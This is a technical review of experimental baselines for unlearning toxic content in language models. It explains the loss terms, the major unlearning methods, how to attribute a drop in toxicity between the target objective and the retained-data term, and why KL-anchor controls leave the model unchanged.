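# Baselines for machine unlearning of toxic content in language models

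## Toxicity unlearning and the question its baselines must answer

Toxicity unlearning alters a trained language model so that it stops producing insults, slurs, threats and similar text, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. They adjust the model's weights to push it away from toxic examples (the forget set), and mix in ordinary, non-toxic text (the retained data) to protect its other abilities. The model often writes less toxic text afterwards, but the cause is hard to identify, because the ordinary text can itself make a model more polite, and fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that its output is too incoherent to be toxic. Baselines are the comparison runs that separate these causes.

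### How a language model comes to write toxic text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, an optimiser makes small changes to the model's weights so that the actual next token in human-written text becomes more probable. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. The loss has no term for whether a sentence is abusive or polite, so the model is trained to predict both in the same way.

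In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the roughly eight million web documents on which OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2, and an open-source replica of similar size. They classed 4.3% of OpenAI's documents and 2.1% of the replica's as toxic. They also gave GPT-2 the opening halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.88 when the opening was toxic and 0.48 when it was harmless.

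"Toxic" in those figures means a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that readers would find a text toxic. A text at 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one at 0.6, but not necessarily more vicious. Gehman and colleagues took their scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial service trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Some papers report the average score over all generated texts, while others report the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 tries, and the two kinds of figures can't be compared directly.

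### Changing the weights, or filtering the output

The simplest remedy is to block toxic output without changing the model. Gehman and colleagues tried a crude version that set the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. The probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt fell only from 0.88 to 0.81, which suggests that much toxic text contains no swearwords. Better filters exist, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that they all leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

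Unlearning changes a model's weights to weaken its underlying tendency to produce toxic content. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removal through the parameters from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output while its source may remain recoverable. It adds that a parameter change alone does not establish removal.

### The two-term loss

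Most methods minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retained}}$$

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) write it this way in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use λ for the weight in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues weight each part and allow an optional penalty for moving away from the original parameters.

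The target objective, L_target, is the part of the fine-tuning objective computed on the forget set. It falls as the model moves away from the toxic examples. Liu and colleagues note that these examples need not come from the model's own training data. Often they stand in for toxic text in general, and the hope is that the effect will spread to it.

The retained-data term, L_retained, is included because toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary grammar, so lowering their probability can also lower the probability of ordinary text. The term commonly takes one of two forms. Cross-entropy on retained data continues normal training on ordinary text, so it can teach the model something new. A KL anchor penalises any difference between the edited model's next-token probabilities on that text and those of the starting model (the model before any unlearning), so it only keeps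 the model's predictions there close to the original ones.

The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and its value varies widely. Atil and colleagues let training adjust α and ended with 78 for Mistral-7B and 0.41 for Olmo3-7B. The two terms differ in scale, so a weight of 78 does not mean that the retained data had 78 times the influence. The meaning of α also varies, even within one paper. In the main method of *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), α multiplies the retained-data term and 1 − α multiplies the term that erases toxic features. In the paper's version of another method, α weights the forget loss.

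### The main target objectives

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the cross-entropy on the forget set, so each step makes the toxic examples less probable. The cross-entropy can rise without limit, and the method used alone tends to wreck the model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) set out to prevent this collapse.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** needs a preferred and a rejected continuation for each prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In toxicity work the preferred continuation is polite text, so DPO's target objective has some of the same effect as training on the retained data.

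**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** keeps only the rejected half. Zhang and colleagues define its loss, averaged over the forget set, as

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_{\text{edited}}}{p_{\text{starting}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where each p is the probability that the model in question gives to the toxic text, and β is a positive setting. Once the edited model finds an example much less probable than the starting model did, the ratio nears zero and the push fades, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

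**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to a prediction. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed point along a random direction, so that later layers receive noise. A retained-data term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the frozen starting model. RMU was developed to remove hazardous knowledge and later tried on toxicity by others.

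### Perplexity

A toxicity score carries no information about whether the text makes sense. For that, experimenters lean on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured a perplexity of 28.0 for GPT-2 small before any unlearning.

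"Perplexity" can refer to two quantities. Held-out perplexity measures how badly the edited model predicts neutral human-written text such as WikiText, and a rise suggests damage. Output perplexity measures how improbable the edited model's own writing is under another model, and researchers use it to measure fluency.

### What a fall in toxicity leaves open

Gehman and colleagues gave an early reason for caution when they continued ordinary training of GPT-2 on only non-toxic web documents. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.88 to 0.59 after toxic prompts, and from 0.48 to 0.23 after harmless ones. Training on toxic documents instead raised the chances to 0.96 and 0.77, so extra training alone does not explain the drop. An unlearning method whose retained-data term is cross-entropy on polite text includes the same kind of training that produced this drop.

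Damage to a model can also lower its toxicity score. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 small, DPO reduced the average toxicity score on their toxic test samples from 0.28 to 0.151 and RMU reduced it to 0.153, but RMU's continuations of toxic prompts were largely unintelligible. That is clearer evidence of damage than RMU's perplexity on toxic continuations, which rose from 18 to 2,080, because a model that has unlearned toxic text ought to predict it badly. The paper's own method, REPO, also raised that perplexity, to 71, but left perplexity on non-toxic continuations largely unchanged.

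A drop in toxicity has at least three possible explanations. The target objective may have weakened the tendency to write toxic text, training on the retained data may have made the model politer, or the fine-tuning may have broken the model. More than one can be true, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their contributions. A careful experiment therefore compares the starting model with three trained versions, one using both the target and retained-data terms and one using each term alone. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained one model on non-toxic continuations alone, to check that their improvement did not come solely from the retained data. They trained it with cross-entropy, but REPO's retained-data term is a KL anchor, so this control does not test that term alone.

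### Why toxicity is unlike a fact or a book

Much unlearning research began with deleting specific data, such as one person's records or one copyrighted book. In those cases, the forget set contains everything that must be removed, and success has a clear standard, which is the model that would have resulted from training without those documents. A model's tendency to insult people comes from hundreds of thousands of documents, most of them unidentified, and from toxic sentences in documents that pass as clean, so there is no complete list to use as a forget set.

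In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) build their argument on this difference. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of listed examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. They count toxic language among the targets that have broadened the meaning of "unlearning". The two goals can require very different changes to a model. Suppose the forget set holds a thousand insults that the model never memorised. Untraining them would require almost no change, because many other insults taught the model the same habits, while unlearning the behaviour would require a large one. The ideal comparison for unlearning would be a model trained without any examples of the behaviour, but they concede that it may be impossible in practice to specify that full set.

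Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset and call the rest alignment, suppression or editing. Papers on toxicity have mostly kept the word "unlearning", but the choice of name matters little here, since both groups conclude that the two goals need different baselines. For instance, a standard check on deletion tests whether an outsider can detect that particular sentences were in the training data, but a model could pass it and still produce insults.

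Toxicity and factual recall also seem to work differently inside the network. Drawing on earlier studies of model internals, Atil and colleagues describe factual recall as fairly well localised, depending on activations at a few positions in a sentence, such as the subject, within particular ranges of layers (the successive stages of the network). Toxicity looks more diffuse. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at multiple layers of Llama3.1-8B to find the direction in the activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text. The direction shifted with depth, and most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

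They then tried one objective on both problems. Their variant of RMU, designed for hazardous knowledge, cut toxicity by only 2–3%. A different objective, which flattened the toxicity direction in nine layers at once, cut toxicity by 6–24% in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. When they intervened in only one or two layers of Llama3.1-8B, toxicity stayed near its original level.

An objective made for unlearning knowledge does not work reliably even on knowledge. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and remaining exam accuracy into one score, where higher is better. On hazardous knowledge, their RMU variant raised that score from 0.28 to 0.43 for Mistral-7B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Olmo3-7B, but it barely changed the score for Qwen2.5-7B and reduced it to zero for Llama3.1-8B. The toxicity result still gives good reason to doubt that a method proven on facts will work on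 toxicity.

Both toxicity attempts used WikiText as the retained data, with the same form of retained-data term, so the gap between drops of 2–3% and 6–24% suggests that the target objective made a difference, although α could have settled at a different value in each. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of training on WikiText, because it compares the new method with the starting model and two versions of RMU but not with a model trained on WikiText alone. The 2–3% drop is small enough that training on the Wikipedia articles might account for all of it.

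## Choosing the runs and dividing the gain between the two terms

Separating the two terms takes at least four runs, all tested for toxicity on the same prompts. Atil and colleagues' comparison lacks one of the four, the run that trains on the retained data alone.

| Run | Target objective | Retained-data term | Toxicity | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | off | off | $T_0$ | 50 |
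| Retained-data-only run | off | on | $T_R$ | 42 |
| Forget-only run | on | off | $T_F$ | 5 |
| Full method | on | on | $T_{FR}$ | 15 |

The scores in the last column are made up, but they could represent the percentage of prompts that draw a toxic continuation. The four rows cover every combination of the two terms, so we can see whether one term changes the effect of the other. *HyperSHAP* (2025), a method for explaining how training settings affect a model's performance, evaluates every subset of changed settings for the same reason.

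### Dividing the gain

In the example, the full method lowers toxicity by 35 points, from 50 to 15. The retained-data term alone contributes

$$T_0 - T_R = 50 - 42 = 8$$

and the target objective adds, on top of it,

$$T_R - T_{FR} = 42 - 15 = 27.$$

This division suits most experiments because the 27 points are the gain from adding the target objective to plain training on ordinary text.

The two terms can also be added in the opposite order, using the same scores. The target objective alone lowers toxicity by $T_0 - T_F = 45$ points, and adding the retained-data term then changes the gain by $T_F - T_{FR} = -10$. The retained-data term is credited with 8 points if it is added first and −10 if it is added last. Both divisions add up to 35, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows for financial forecasts that every order splits the total exactly. The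 sums are therefore no reason to prefer one order.

*Concorde* (2025) describes the same problem in computer hardware. When engineers shrink both a processor's cache and its load queue (a buffer for pending memory reads), the order of the changes determines which one they blame for the lost speed.

The credit depends on the order because the terms interact. The size of the interaction is

$$T_R + T_F - T_0 - T_{FR} = 42 + 5 - 50 - 15 = -18.$$

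A negative value means that the two terms together lower toxicity by less than the sum of their separate effects, here 35 points instead of 8 + 45 = 53. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, since toxicity started at 50 and cannot fall below zero. But that limit doesn't explain all of it. The retained-data-only run left 84% of the original toxicity and the forget-only run left 10%. If those proportions had multiplied, the full method would have ended at 4.2 instead of 15.

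Averaging the two orders gives the retained-data term (8 − 10)/2 = −1 point and the target objective (27 + 45)/2 = 36. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, gives each term its solo effect plus half the interaction. *SaSi* (2025), a machine-learning paper on finding particles in microscope images, uses it to divide an accuracy gain between two components of its method. The average does not depend on the order, but it can mislead. A reader who saw only the −1 might conclude that the retained-data term had almost no effect, when it lowered toxicity by 8 points in one comparison and raised it by 10 in the other.

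The retained-data term can also raise toxicity on its own, making $T_0 - T_R$ negative. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, found a similar effect on harmful answers when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with built-in safety training, on medical instructions alone. The share of harmful questions that drew an unsafe answer rose from 7% to 16%, so the retained-data term contributed −9 points. Any unlearning method that used the same retained data would have to offset that rise before it showed any gain over the starting model, so a before-and-after comparison would understate the target objective's effect.

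To compare models with different starting toxicity, experimenters can divide each contribution by $T_0$, which turns the 8 and 27 points into 16% and 54% of the original toxicity. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) similarly scales its scores to the original model to make them comparable across models. Experimenters still need the retained-data-only run when they scale the results. Each measurement also has sampling error, and the interaction combines the errors of all four measurements.

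### When one model has collapsed

Dividing the gain this way assumes that a lower score means the same thing in every run. Suppose the forget-only model in the example scored 5 because it wrote gibberish. Its 45-point gain would then measure damage to the model, and the −10 points would partly measure how much the retained data restored its ability to write sentences, some of them toxic. The average would mix this recovery with the effect of polite text.

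The average can change even when the full method does not. If the experimenter trained the broken forget-only model longer and its score fell from 5 to 0, the retained-data term's averaged credit would drop from −1 to −3.5. The 8 and 27 points would stay the same because neither depends on the forget-only run. They are therefore the figures to report when that run collapses, provided the other three models still write coherent text.

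Collapse is common enough to plan for. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, then measured its held-out perplexity on WikiText and its average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.81 | 66.9% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 48.13 | 35.6% |
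| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy on retained data | 15.75 | 58.3% |

Both trained models scored zero for overlap with the books' actual text. The retained data made no difference on that measure of forgetting, but it prevented much of the damage.

How much a forget-only run damages the model depends on the target objective. In the same experiment, NPO alone left perplexity at 35.71 and accuracy at 54.7%, a milder decline than under gradient ascent. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training with its target objective and no retained data achieved substantial forgetting and preserved some of the model's other abilities.

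That last test used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that including retained data in the loss helped but did not guarantee a working model. Some models trained this way began producing gibberish after only two passes over the forget set. The full method therefore needs the same coherence check as the forget-only run.

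### Matching the training budgets

The subtraction $T_R - T_{FR}$ isolates the effect of the target objective only if nothing else differs between the two runs. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) and use the same optimiser, learning rate and schedule. They should also use the same retained examples in the same order, and the same retained-data loss as the full method.

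Published settings do not always let a reader check this. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained every method on GPT-2 small for ten epochs (passes over the training data) in batches of 128 examples, but set the learning rate separately for each method, from one millionth for DPO and NPO to ten times that for another method. Their table of settings omits the control trained only on non-toxic continuations. If that control's learning rate was too low, training would barely change the model, which would make the target objective look more important than it is.

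The number of steps and the amount of retained text need separate attention. Some methods process a toxic batch and a retained batch together in each step. Deleting the target objective from the loss then leaves both quantities unchanged. But consider a method that alternates, with 500 steps on toxic text and 500 on retained text. The experimenter has to choose between two controls:

- **Matching retained tokens** gives a control of 500 steps. It tests what the retained text in the full method would have done alone, so it is the better choice for dividing the gain. The experimenter can skip the toxic steps without compressing the schedule, so that each retained batch meets the same learning rate as before.
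- **Matching steps** gives a control of 1,000 steps, with twice as much retained text. It tests whether the toxic half of the training was worth its cost. If this control reaches the same toxicity as the full method, the experimenter could have spent the whole budget on ordinary text.

The same choice arises when a method builds each batch from equal numbers of toxic and ordinary examples. If an experimenter removes the toxic examples and replaces them with more ordinary ones, the batch size stays the same but the number of ordinary examples in each batch doubles.

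Reporting run lengths in steps and tokens avoids the confusion that epochs cause. Maini and colleagues define an epoch as one pass over the forget set, with one randomly chosen retained example for each forgotten one. In their largest task, the forget set has 400 question-and-answer pairs and the retained set has 3,600. Five epochs on the retained data alone would therefore process nine times as much retained text as five epochs of the full method.

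### Stopping and tuning

The result also depends on when training stops. Ji and colleagues followed a model as it unlearned facts about Isaac Newton through gradient ascent with a KL anchor. After one epoch, it still gave Newton's date and place of birth. After five, it declined to answer, but it also declined to say when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, a fact the retained data did not cover. After ten, it repeated the word "Christmas" over and over. Each checkpoint would produce a different $T_{FR}$.

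In their tests on TOFU, Ji and colleagues reported each method's results from the epoch with the best forgetting score. If toxicity researchers chose the epoch with the lowest toxicity, they would favour runs that had started to collapse. They would also bias the comparison if they picked the best epoch for the full method but used the last one for the control. If runs stop only when toxicity reaches a target such as 15, the retained-data-only run may never stop. The simplest fair rule is to fix the number of steps in advance. Scoring every run at the same series of checkpoints takes more compute, but it shows whether the division of the gain between the two terms is stable.

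Unequal tuning can also bias the comparison. Sasaki and colleagues tried several values for the weight that balances forgetting against retention and reported the best, but a run trained only on retained data has no such weight to tune. If an experimenter tries 20 settings for the full method and one for the control, some of the apparent benefit of the target objective may come from the extra tuning.

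Running the control with the full method's settings shows what the retained-data term contributes under those settings. Tuning the control separately, with as many attempts as the full method had and the same selection rule, shows how well the simpler method can do. Experimenters with the resources for both should run both, since beating only the untuned control is weak evidence that a target objective is better.

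### Why removing a term does not simply shrink the updates

It seems natural to expect that a run with one term will make smaller changes to the model than a run with two. That holds for plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient (how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases). Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define it, the optimiser changes a weight by

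$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both shrink tenfold, and the step stays almost the same.

Zheng and Song (2026), in *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write Adam's update for a two-term loss as the sum of two parts, one for each term, both divided by the same $\sqrt{\hat v}$. They studied networks that solve physics equations, but the decomposition holds for any two-term loss.

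Suppose that, for one weight, the target objective has a steady gradient of 9 and the retained-data term has a steady gradient of 1. In the full method, Adam divides both by their combined size, 10, so the retained-data term supplies a tenth of a step that is roughly the size of the learning rate. In the retained-data-only run, Adam divides 1 by 1, so the same term supplies a whole step of that size. It therefore moves the weight ten times as far, although the learning rate has not changed.

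A retained-data-only run can therefore push the model further towards the retained text than the same term did inside the full method. If that text lowers toxicity, using this run as the control will tend to overstate the retained-data term's contribution and understate the target objective's. The bias isn't certain, because gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$, so Adam takes smaller steps. A model that already predicts the retained text well may have such gradients.

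Adjusting the weight on the retained-data term doesn't solve the problem. In their full method, Sasaki and colleagues multiplied that term by 0.4 for three of their models and by 0.05 for the fourth when retaining medical skills, while their control used it at full strength. Under plain gradient descent, the retained-data gradient would have 2.5 or 20 times as much weight in the control. Under Adam, scaling a loss that has only one term has almost no effect, so applying the 0.4 or 0.05 to the control would barely change it.

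*AdaTask* (2022) avoids the shared denominator by keeping separate running averages for each task, so removing one term would not change the scaling of the other. However, adopting it would also change the full method being tested. It is easier to keep Adam, repeat the control at a few lower learning rates, and record how far each run moves the weights from the starting model. If $T_R$ hardly varies across those runs, the rescaling probably matters little.

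### Switching off only the targeted component

Besides minimising two losses, many methods add parts to the network, delete parts of it or finish with a repair stage, and any of these steps could affect the result. To account for this, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, built a control that went through all of their procedure except the targeted component.

Their method adds spare neurons to a small language model and trains it from scratch, steering much of what it learns from the forget set into those neurons. The researchers then delete the neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on retained data to repair the damage. The control had the same spare neurons, deletion and repair, but no steering. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on the forget set in the full method but had a negligible effect in the control, so the steering, not the deletion or repair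 alone, caused the forgetting.

The experiment used a different forget set, children's stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such stories, not what it wrote. The repair stage used only 64 stories, after training on 400,000, and usually reached its best point within two steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether hundreds of steps on polite text would make a model less toxic.

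The design carries over to toxicity more easily than the result does. Sasaki and colleagues, for instance, add a rule that replaces the model's output with a fixed refusal when its predictions are close to random. A control for such a method should use the same rule, even if the rule rarely applies to a fluent model. Otherwise the gap between $T_R$ and $T_{FR}$ includes the effects of both the refusals and the target objective.

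## Building the retained-data-only run

For many published methods, removing the target objective from the loss and training on what is left would leave the starting model unchanged, because the retained-data term only penalizes departures from that model. Building a useful control requires decisions about both the loss and the training text.

### Why an anchor trains nothing on its own

The KL anchor takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At one position in a retained text, let p(v) be the starting model's probability for token v, and q(v) the probability under the model in training. The anchor is the average over all positions of

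$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The starting model stays frozen, so only q depends on the weights. The gradient with respect to those weights is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla\log q(v)=-\sum_v \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla q(v).$$

When training begins, q equals p and every ratio is 1, which leaves

$$-\sum_v \nabla q(v)=-\nabla\sum_v q(v)=-\nabla 1=0,$$

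because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. With a zero gradient the optimiser changes nothing, so q still equals p at the next step, and at every step after that.

Some methods, such as the one in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), use KL(q‖p), which puts the edited model q first. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, chose KL(p‖q) because it pushes the edited model to keep covering everything the original might write. Both directions have zero gradient at the start, when the two models agree and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The same is true of the squared difference in log-probabilities, an option in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), and of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, note the zero starting gradient for both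 KL and Jensen–Shannon.

RMU anchors the model's activations instead of its predictions. If h(x) stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀(x) for those of the frozen one, its retained-data term and gradient are

$$\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2\,J^{\top}\bigl(h(x)-h_0(x)\bigr),$$

where J records how each activation changes with each weight. The bracket is zero at the start, so the gradient is too. Atil and colleagues replaced the squared distance with one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations. That angle also starts at zero, where the cosine is at its maximum and therefore flat. Training on the Wikipedia articles alone therefore can't explain even the 2–3% drop in toxicity that their RMU variant achieved, small as it was.

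In the full method, an anchor takes effect one step late, because p and q separate only after the target objective has moved the model. Singh and colleagues found that this delay can do lasting harm. When they trained a model towards a fixed refusal with KL for both terms, the target objective's gradient was large at first while the anchor's was close to zero, and the quality of the model's answers fell early and did not recover.

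The anchor can also be too weak to keep the loss on retained text from rising. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) lists RMU runs on a language-forgetting task in which that loss rose from 4.94 to 5.46 at a learning rate of 0.00001, and to 9.49 at 0.00007. In a run with only the anchor term, it would have stayed at 4.94.

For a method with an anchor, then, T_R equals T_0, and the experimenter can fill in that row of the table without training. Adding the retained-data term first doesn't change toxicity, so the term affects toxicity only through its interaction with the target objective. In the invented example from the previous section, T_R would be 50 instead of 42, and the target objective would account for the full 35 points.

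### How an anchor-only run can drift

Three ordinary features of training software can break this result.

Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training. If it is active in the trained model but not in the frozen copy, their outputs will differ even with identical weights, so the anchor will have a gradient.

Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, whatever the loss. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues set it to 0.001 for GPT-2 small, with a learning rate of two millionths for REPO. Ten passes over all 24,576 of their text pairs would take 1,920 steps. If the optimiser applies the decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does, the weights would shrink by about four parts in a million over those steps. If it adds the decay to the gradient, Adam could rescale this small, steady term into steps nearly as large as the learning rate. A weight of 0.1 could then shrink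 by up to 4%, although the anchor would counteract this once the predictions changed.

Rounding can make the frozen and trained copies disagree slightly, especially if the software stores them at different precisions. Adam can enlarge these errors. Errors with random signs mostly cancel, but errors from a consistent mismatch in precision may not.

A short anchor-only run is a quick way to test the code. With dropout and weight decay off, the weights should barely change. If toxicity falls noticeably, the likely cause is a bug.

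### What cross-entropy tests instead

Cross-entropy does move the model. The difference is easiest to see in the gradients with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\text{KL anchor: } q-p \qquad\qquad \text{cross-entropy: } q-e_y$$

Here e_y is a list with a 1 for the actual next token and a 0 for every other token. The anchor pulls the model towards its earlier prediction, while cross-entropy trains it to predict the token in the text. If the starting model gave that token a probability of 0.3, cross-entropy would push that probability up from the first step.

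This run is an exact control if the full method also uses cross-entropy on retained data. If the full method uses an anchor instead, the cross-entropy run tests whether ordinary training on the same text would have lowered toxicity as much, which is useful to know because ordinary training is simpler. But the run doesn't measure what the anchor contributed. If it lowered toxicity by 8 points, that wouldn't show that the retained data supplied 8 of the full method's 35 points, since the model learns nothing new from an anchor on that data.

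Published controls often change more than the loss. In their harmful-answer experiment, Yao and colleagues also changed the text. Their full method applied a KL anchor to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions and answers, while their control was ordinary fine-tuning on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, however, describe their cross-entropy control for REPO, an anchored method, as training on the same retained samples.

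*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline that differs more from the full method. The full method trains a copy of the model to be more harmful and to diverge from the original on normal questions from TruthfulQA, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The baseline fine-tunes the model directly on safe answers from another dataset, so it is a fair competing method but not the full method with one term removed.

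An experimenter who wants an exact control for an anchored method can run the full method a second time, with cross-entropy in place of the anchor. The cross-entropy run then has a partner that differs only in the target objective. Evidence on the cost of this swap is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy alone did not preserve normal behaviour well and that a KL anchor worked best. Ji and colleagues compared the two under the same target objectives when unlearning the Harry Potter books, and got a different result:

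| Target objective | WikiText perplexity, cross-entropy | WikiText perplexity, KL anchor | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 15.75 | 17.59 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| DPO | 16.98 | 18.43 | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| NPO | 14.85 | 15.44 | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Cross-entropy had the lower perplexity in all three pairs and the higher accuracy in two, so the swap does not necessarily ruin a method. These results are for forgetting a book, and the results might differ for toxicity.

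A paper should always state which loss its control used. Most readers will take "fine-tuned on the retained data" to mean cross-entropy, but a reader who assumes that the full method also used cross-entropy may attribute its effect to the wrong loss term.

### Choosing the retained text

An exact control uses the same retained text as the full method, so choosing that text is part of designing the whole experiment. Published work on toxic or harmful output uses four sources for this text.

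| Retained text | Used by | Shared with the forget set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic continuations of the same prompts | Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Prompts, topic and format | A language model wrote them |
| Safe answers from the same dataset | Liu, Dou and colleagues, in their control | Format and type of question | They demonstrate the desired behaviour |
| Encyclopedia text | Atil and colleagues | Little | It often overlaps with the perplexity test |
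| Books | Yao and colleagues, in their control | Little, unless the forget set is also prose | Dialogue can contain insults |

Toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompts give the closest match. In the dataset that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used, each prompt comes from a WikiText sentence and has two machine-written endings. The non-toxic ending comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The toxic one comes from PPLM, which steers a model's activations during generation, here towards toxicity. The pairing keeps topic and length similar, so toxicity is the main difference between the sets. Because the prompts come from Wikipedia, the pairs cover a narrow range of subjects and styles, and success on them may not carry over to online arguments.

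**Safe answers** from the same dataset match the format of the harmful ones and show the model how to respond when a question invites harm. Liu, Dou and colleagues took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the harmful answers in their forget set. A control trained on safe answers is hard to beat, but it may have information that the full method lacks. Yao and colleagues, for instance, designed their method for cases in which nobody has written good answers to the harmful questions. If the full method is not trained on the safe answers, a better result from the control may only show that good examples help.

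Encyclopedia text is neutral and easy to obtain, but it is also formal, written in the third person and almost free of direct address. Training on it with cross-entropy could lower toxicity by making the model sound like a reference work, since an encyclopedic reply to a rude message will get a low toxicity score even if it is irrelevant.

Yao and colleagues picked BookCorpus because it was part of the original training data of OPT, one of the model families they tested. It is therefore a reasonable sample of what the model had already learned, but books contain quarrels, so not all of the text is polite. An experimenter who uses books should first score the passages for toxicity and remove the worst. Otherwise, the control could train the model on the behaviour that the full method is meant to remove.

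If a retained example pairs a hostile question with a calm answer, computing cross-entropy over the whole example trains the model to predict the hostile question as well as the answer. Yao and colleagues computed their losses on the answer alone and found this much more effective for unlearning. The retained-data-only run should compute its loss on the same tokens as the full method's retained-data term.

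### When format gives the answer away

Yao and colleagues warn that a model can learn to tell the forget set from the retained data by format alone. Suppose the forget set consists of questions with abusive answers and the retained data consists of encyclopedia paragraphs. The model can satisfy both loss terms by writing nonsense after any question and normal prose after any paragraph. Its toxicity score on questions would fall to almost zero and its perplexity on Wikipedia would hardly change, but it would also answer harmless questions with nonsense and might still continue a hateful paragraph.

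A retained-data-only run can't reveal this shortcut. It isn't trained on the forget set, so nothing in its training teaches it to treat questions differently from paragraphs, and the shortcut's effect on T_R − T_FR looks like a success for the target objective. Detecting the shortcut requires testing with harmless prompts in the forget set's format and toxic prompts in the retained data's format.

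Yao and colleagues propose giving both sets the same format as a remedy, which is why they retained TruthfulQA when unlearning harmful answers. Their BookCorpus control doesn't follow that rule. Format can matter a lot, as their Harry Potter experiment shows. OPT-1.3B leaked text from the novel on 78% of attempts after fine-tuning on BookCorpus, up from 15%, which they attribute to the model becoming better at continuing book text in general.

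Work on hazardous knowledge seems to support the opposite approach. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU's predecessor, collected retained texts on biology and computer security, close in subject to the forget set, but got better results with WikiText. It explains that retained data with distinct content avoids reteaching the model what it should forget. A later competition entry, *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), replaced WikiText with retained data matched to its task and found that RMU still worked.

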